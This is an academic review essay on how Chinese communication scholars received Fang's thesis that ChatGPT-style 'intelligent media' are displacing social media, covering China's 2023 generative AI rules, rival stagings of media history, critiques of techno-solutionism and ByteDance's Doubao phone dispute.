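China regulated generative AI faster than the Collingridge dilemma would suggest. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in April 2023, a month after the governance article appeared, and the final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. Officials softened the rules before finalizing them. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee, but the final text requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Issuing provisional rules early and revising them is a reasonable answer to the dilemma. There is no evidence that the article influenced the drafting.

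The measures are narrower than what Fang later proposed. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt systems that an organisation develops or uses only internally. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", use lawful training data, and stop and remove illegal content. If their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people, they must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. A police force's internal use of a model to predict crime would fall outside these rules, though Fang's group wants such uses to be among the first to require assessments. Other Chinese laws fill part of the gap. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, for instance, lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them.

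The measures also work best when a company runs the model itself, because it can then block an answer or retrain the system. They don't cover, for example, a hospital in Nairobi that has downloaded Qwen. *中国开源人工智能大模型对弥合全球数字鸿沟的贡献及风险应对* (2026), a Chinese study of open models and the digital divide, warns that the spread of these models abroad creates conflicts over who controls data and whether open licences are compatible with intellectual property law. It recommends that countries agree on rules for moving data across borders and align some of their domestic law with international rules.

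## How did Chinese communication scholars receive these ideas?

Few scholars have responded directly to Fang. At least one later article on AI regulation draws on his and his co-authors' account of the Collingridge dilemma. Several scholars reached similar conclusions about ChatGPT without citing him or arguing with him. The sharpest criticism is of Chinese writing on ChatGPT in general, and only part of it applies to Fang.

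### Citations and silence

The governance article has the clearest outside use. A 2024 article in a Zhejiang University journal, on how to regulate generative AI, lists it second among 36 references, straight after Collingridge's own book, which suggests that it helped to introduce the dilemma. The Zhejiang article's recommendations include a Chinese government committee to review AI for safety, checks before a product reaches the market, and a duty on private companies to open some of their data for the public good. Fang and his co-authors, in their separate 2024 article on Sora, gave first priority to global cooperation. The Zhejiang article is therefore closer to Fang's diagnosis than to his remedy, and since it appeared in a journal of Fang's own university, it is modest evidence of wider influence.

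Zhang Hongzhong and Xu Hongsheng (2024) did not cite Fang's article on the communication revolution in *智能传播时代的范式转变* ("Paradigm shift in the era of intelligent communication"), a survey where one might expect to find it. The survey drew ten main ideas from the previous year's research on media technology. Eight of its 39 references have ChatGPT in the title, but none is by Fang. Another review of the year, *涌现的问题域* ("Emerging problem domains"), sorted the research on new media into six themes, such as human–machine relations and new ways of producing knowledge. Short video and livestreaming had their own theme, but the end of social media's dominance did not.

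Some scholars' failure to cite Fang is weaker evidence of how they received his ideas, because they cite mainly themselves. All seven references in Zhang Hongzhong's 2025 essay on the structure of communication are to his own work or to a news item about him. In his 2025 essay on intelligent communication, Yu Guoming, whose name recurs throughout this literature, cites no Chinese journal articles except those he co-wrote. These scholars may not have rejected Fang's argument, and may not even have read it.

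Many other scholars also announced a new era. Wang and Cao, in *Research on the Communication Characteristics, Logic and Paradigm of ChatGPT*, called the program a new engine of knowledge production. *技术跨越的可能* (2024) ("The potential for technological leapfrogging") went further than Fang by describing conversation with machines as gradually replacing conversation between people. *生成式AI:传播领域的新质生产力* (2024) predicted revolutionary change in the whole structure of communication and called generative AI a "new-quality productive force", a slogan of Chinese economic policy. *智能云传播* (2024) named the coming period the age of "intelligent cloud communication". Because such announcements were common, a resemblance to Fang's ideas is poor evidence that anyone got them from him.

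### Other ways of dividing media history

The most useful comparisons are with other scholars who divided media history into stages. They include the two Zhangs and Yu Guoming (2025), who set out his version in *智能传播范式的"理论工具箱"* ("A theoretical toolbox for the paradigm of intelligent communication").

| Scholar | Stages | What changes between them | Start of the latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | Mass, network, social, intelligent | Which kind of media is dominant | ChatGPT |
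| Zhang Hongzhong | PC internet, mobile internet, large-model internet | The shape of the network | 2022, after breaks in 1994 and 2012 |
| Zhang Zhi'an and colleagues | News, public, intelligent communication | Who makes and distributes news | Generative AI |
| Yu | Media as a tool, media as a "social operating system" | What media do in society | No fixed date |

Zhang Hongzhong agrees with Fang about 2022 but thinks little changed at the point where Fang dates the shift from mass to network communication. He argues that early websites worked much like newspapers. Sina and Baidu sent information from a few centres to a huge anonymous audience, and users could do little more than leave comments. During this period, China Central Television's prime-time ratings kept rising and the city newspapers flourished.

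This weakens the historical pattern behind Fang's forecast. If websites only extended mass communication, the dominant form of communication had changed just once before ChatGPT, when social media took over around 2012, and one case is weak evidence for predicting another.

Zhang's account of the newest stage is more helpful to Fang because it explains how power could become concentrated again. On social media, a post may pass through many people before it reaches a reader, and it travels most easily among those who share the same values. A chatbot's users all connect directly to one model, which gives each of them a different answer. Zhang describes three layers, with a few companies that have the computing power, data and algorithms at the centre, specialised models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) in the middle, and users at the edge. The middle layer can look diverse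 while depending on the same few underlying models.

Zhang is also more cautious than Fang about how far this has gone. He writes that social media began to carry the largest flow of information around 2012, while the AI internet is *becoming* an important one. The title of Fang's 2023 article makes a stronger claim, even though Zhang had two more years of evidence.

Toutiao's recommendation feed fits Fang's definition of intelligent media, although it predates ChatGPT by ten years. Zhang and Xu's 2024 survey offers a way to handle this by classing such algorithms as "shallow" AI and ChatGPT as the start of a new stage. The distinction is sensible, but it makes 2022 a change of degree within a development that began in 2012. The survey also shows the risk of relying on English abstracts, since its Chinese text describes large models as re-centralising the network, while the English version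 has "decentralization".

Zhang Zhi'an and colleagues place re-centralisation earlier than Fang does. In their account of journalism, platforms let all sorts of people gather and distribute news, then concentrated control again. Generative AI brought the next shift, to human-machine collaboration, in which professionals, ordinary users and AI produce content together. Zhang and colleagues want journalists to keep checking that content. Their scheme does not include an end to social media's dominance. But they were writing about how to practise and teach journalism, so they had no particular reason to ask whether chatbots would weaken WeChat's position.

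Yu Guoming sees a deeper break between social media and generative AI than either Zhang does. He argues that social media connected people without changing how they think, whereas generative AI "enhances" them. Someone writing an article can use DeepSeek to sort the literature, Midjourney to draw the pictures and Notion AI to polish the prose. Yu calls this distributed cognition, a term from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins for thinking spread across people, tools and surroundings. Fang asks which media control the flow of information, while Yu is more interested in what happens to people's abilities when part of their thinking takes place in a company's software.

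Yu even gives a formula for how well a person works with AI:

E = F × C × M × P

F is the ability to reason from first principles, C the ability to check an algorithm's output critically, M a grounding in subjects such as mathematics and logic, and P the ability to put a problem in a form that a machine can execute. Because Yu multiplies the four, a score near zero on any of them sharply lowers the result. He doesn't explain how to measure them, and the formula fits badly with his claim that AI has removed almost all technical barriers. He says a beginner can ask the program for lessons, but under his formula a beginner who scores zero on P would get nothing from it. He also writes that a farmer who uses a model to improve a crop's genome has computing power and algorithms comparable to a leading laboratory's, which is hard to believe of anyone using a public chatbot.

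### The sceptics

In *永恒悖论* ("An eternal paradox"), Liu Yusi and Yan Wenjie (2024) objected to this kind of confidence. They systematically reviewed papers on ChatGPT's relationship to journalism in CNKI, China's main database of academic journals. They wanted to know how far journalism needed the technology to do its professional work and keep its commitment to public life. They started from the theory of institutionalism, which here means treating journalism as an institution with its own rules and purposes.

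Liu and Yan found that generative AI and digital journalism have different fundamental goals, but that scholars kept urging journalists to solve social problems mainly by adopting the technology. They call this techno-solutionism. A newsroom might use ChatGPT to publish twice as many stories, for example, without exposing any more wrongdoing. They trace the enthusiasm partly to anxiety about innovation, which had earlier centered on big data, virtual reality and the metaverse.

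In his essay, Zhang Hongzhong partly answers Liu and Yan's objection. He writes that he had always considered the metaverse an attractive industry idea, whereas large language models are a real technical breakthrough that everyone can feel. He is right that language models have more substance than the metaverse. But the objection doesn't depend on the technology being fake, because a newspaper can adopt a program that works very well and still have the same owners, censors and shortage of money.

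A book by Li Peng, the head of Sichuan's state broadcaster, gives a good idea of what worries them. In his review of the book, Zhang Hongzhong quotes its equation for an intelligent media organisation:

Intelligent media = intelligent technology × (wise content + think-tank services)

Li has practical experience from leading Cover News, an early digital newspaper whose robot helped host the company's anniversary event in 2017. But his equation multiplies everything else by technology, so a newspaper with excellent reporters and no AI scores zero. Zhang praises the book and adds that media organisations must rebuild themselves around large models, since attaching a few aeroplane parts to a horse-drawn cart won't make it fly.

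Liu and Yan reviewed writing on ChatGPT and journalism, while Fang's two main articles concern the dominance of social media and the regulation of AI, so their criticisms apply less directly to him. He didn't promise that ChatGPT would rescue newspapers, and he thinks intelligent media brings danger as well as progress. But he does share the anxiety about falling behind, most plainly in the comparison with Sputnik. An editor who reads that the age of social media is over has a reason to buy AI tools quickly, whether or not Fang intended that. His later hope that DeepSeek could narrow the divide between rich and poor countries comes closer to techno-solutionism, although he and his colleagues also called for new institutions.

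Hu Yong, who in 2023 had seen ChatGPT mainly as a writer's assistant, was more worried a year later. Liu Chunyi and Hu Yong (2024), in *人机逆转、叙事僵死与无事实时代* ("Human–machine reversal, narrative rigidity and the age of no facts"), accepted that there was a "generative revolution" and examined its drawbacks. They argued that ChatGPT's biases show that the technology isn't neutral. Because it depends on a vast store of existing stories, they expected its own to be formulaic, like the "eight-legged essay", the rigid form required in imperial China's civil service examinations. They also warned that deepfakes (convincing fake images, sound or video) could leave people without agreed facts. Fang could accept all of this, because a medium can become dominant while making public discussion worse.

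Cheng (2023) made a different complaint, that the vocabulary is confused. In *Another "Marginal Breakthrough"*, Cheng noted that well-known scholars used many related terms for the same thing, and asked whether any of these terms deserved a place in communication theory. Cheng posted the paper in October 2023, but its searches date from May 2019, so it is not a reply to Fang or to anything written about ChatGPT.

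Cheng compared terms by counting their search results on CNKI. Chinese has two common words for media, *meijie* (媒介), often translated as "medium", and *meiti* (媒体), which can also mean a media organisation. Terms combining "intelligent" or a similar word with *meijie* produced 121 results in a theme search, against 1,608 for those with *meiti*, so Cheng concluded that usage favoured *meiti*. The most popular full term had 2,118 results in a text search, but Cheng preferred a shorter one, arguing that it was more economical and could absorb more meanings.

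In the end, Cheng accepted the concept of "intelligent media" and defined it as a system that processes and spreads information in a human-like way, using technologies such as AI and big data. This definition covers drones, smart home appliances and a greenhouse that waters itself, which makes it much too broad for Fang's argument that intelligent media are taking over from platforms such as WeChat. Fang and Zhong's 2024 definition is narrower and avoids comparing machines with people, so it is better for studying media power.

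Fang and Zhong had their own complaint in 2024, that myths about AI were misleading the field. They warned against taking the word "intelligence" literally. This is a good answer to Cheng's talk of human-like machines, but it doesn't answer Liu and Yan, because an editor can know that ChatGPT is a statistical model without a mind and still expect it to save the newspaper.

### How scholars use "intelligent media" now

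"Intelligent communication" has become an ordinary name for a research area. The April 2024 issue of the Global Journal of Media Studies (2024) has a section with that title, which begins with Liu and Yan's criticism. The articles after it cover topics including whether feeling a relationship with ChatGPT makes people who avoid close attachments less willing to accept it, and how well generative AI can classify texts for researchers. Scholars can do this work without deciding whether social media's dominance has ended.

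Scholars often use "intelligent media era" even more loosely. Ma Zhong and Huang Jing (2025) use it to mean a time of algorithms, big data, AI and virtual and augmented reality in *智媒时代记者媒介素养的价值重塑与提升路径*, an article on the skills journalists need. Zheng Haihao and Zhao Xinyi (2024) say the era has already arrived in *智媒时代非物质文化遗产的视听传播创新研究*, an article on presenting traditional culture in sound and video. They credit 5G, cloud computing and the internet of things as well as AI. Neither article uses ChatGPT as the era's starting point.

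Sun Wei, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, offers the most ambitious recent version of these ideas. In *论智能媒介的生成性* ("On the generativity of intelligent media"), Sun (2026) argues that media scholars have concentrated too much on how media represent the world. Intelligent media first produced text and pictures, but they can now also act. A self-driving car senses the road, makes a decision and moves, without a person interpreting a message in between. Sun therefore makes "operation" the central idea. The main question becomes whether a system can get something done, and whether its output is true becomes part of that question.

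This use of the concept is far from Fang's. He compares kinds of media that compete to supply information, and it is unclear what a self-driving car would compete with. Yu Guoming has been moving in a similar direction. The title of his 2026 article, *从"内容中介"到"认知基建"* ("From 'content intermediary' to 'cognitive infrastructure'"), describes the media industry's future as something closer to a utility than a publisher.

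Sun's best example nevertheless bears directly on Fang's forecast. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance presented a phone with its Doubao assistant built into the system. A user could ask the assistant to choose a present for a child and add it to a shopping basket, and it would do this through other companies' apps, using what it already knew about the child's age and interests. WeChat, Taobao, Pinduoduo and other large platforms promptly resisted it. Sun attributes this mainly to their fear that users would come to reach everything on the phone through the assistant, and that it would collect data now scattered among the platforms.

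The older platforms evidently thought that intelligent media could take their power, as Fang had predicted, and they were still strong enough to fight back. Sun suggests that personal AI agents may give people ownership of their data, since many of these products promise it. The dispute over the Doubao phone is hard to reconcile with this optimism, because the companies were fighting over which of them would hold that data.
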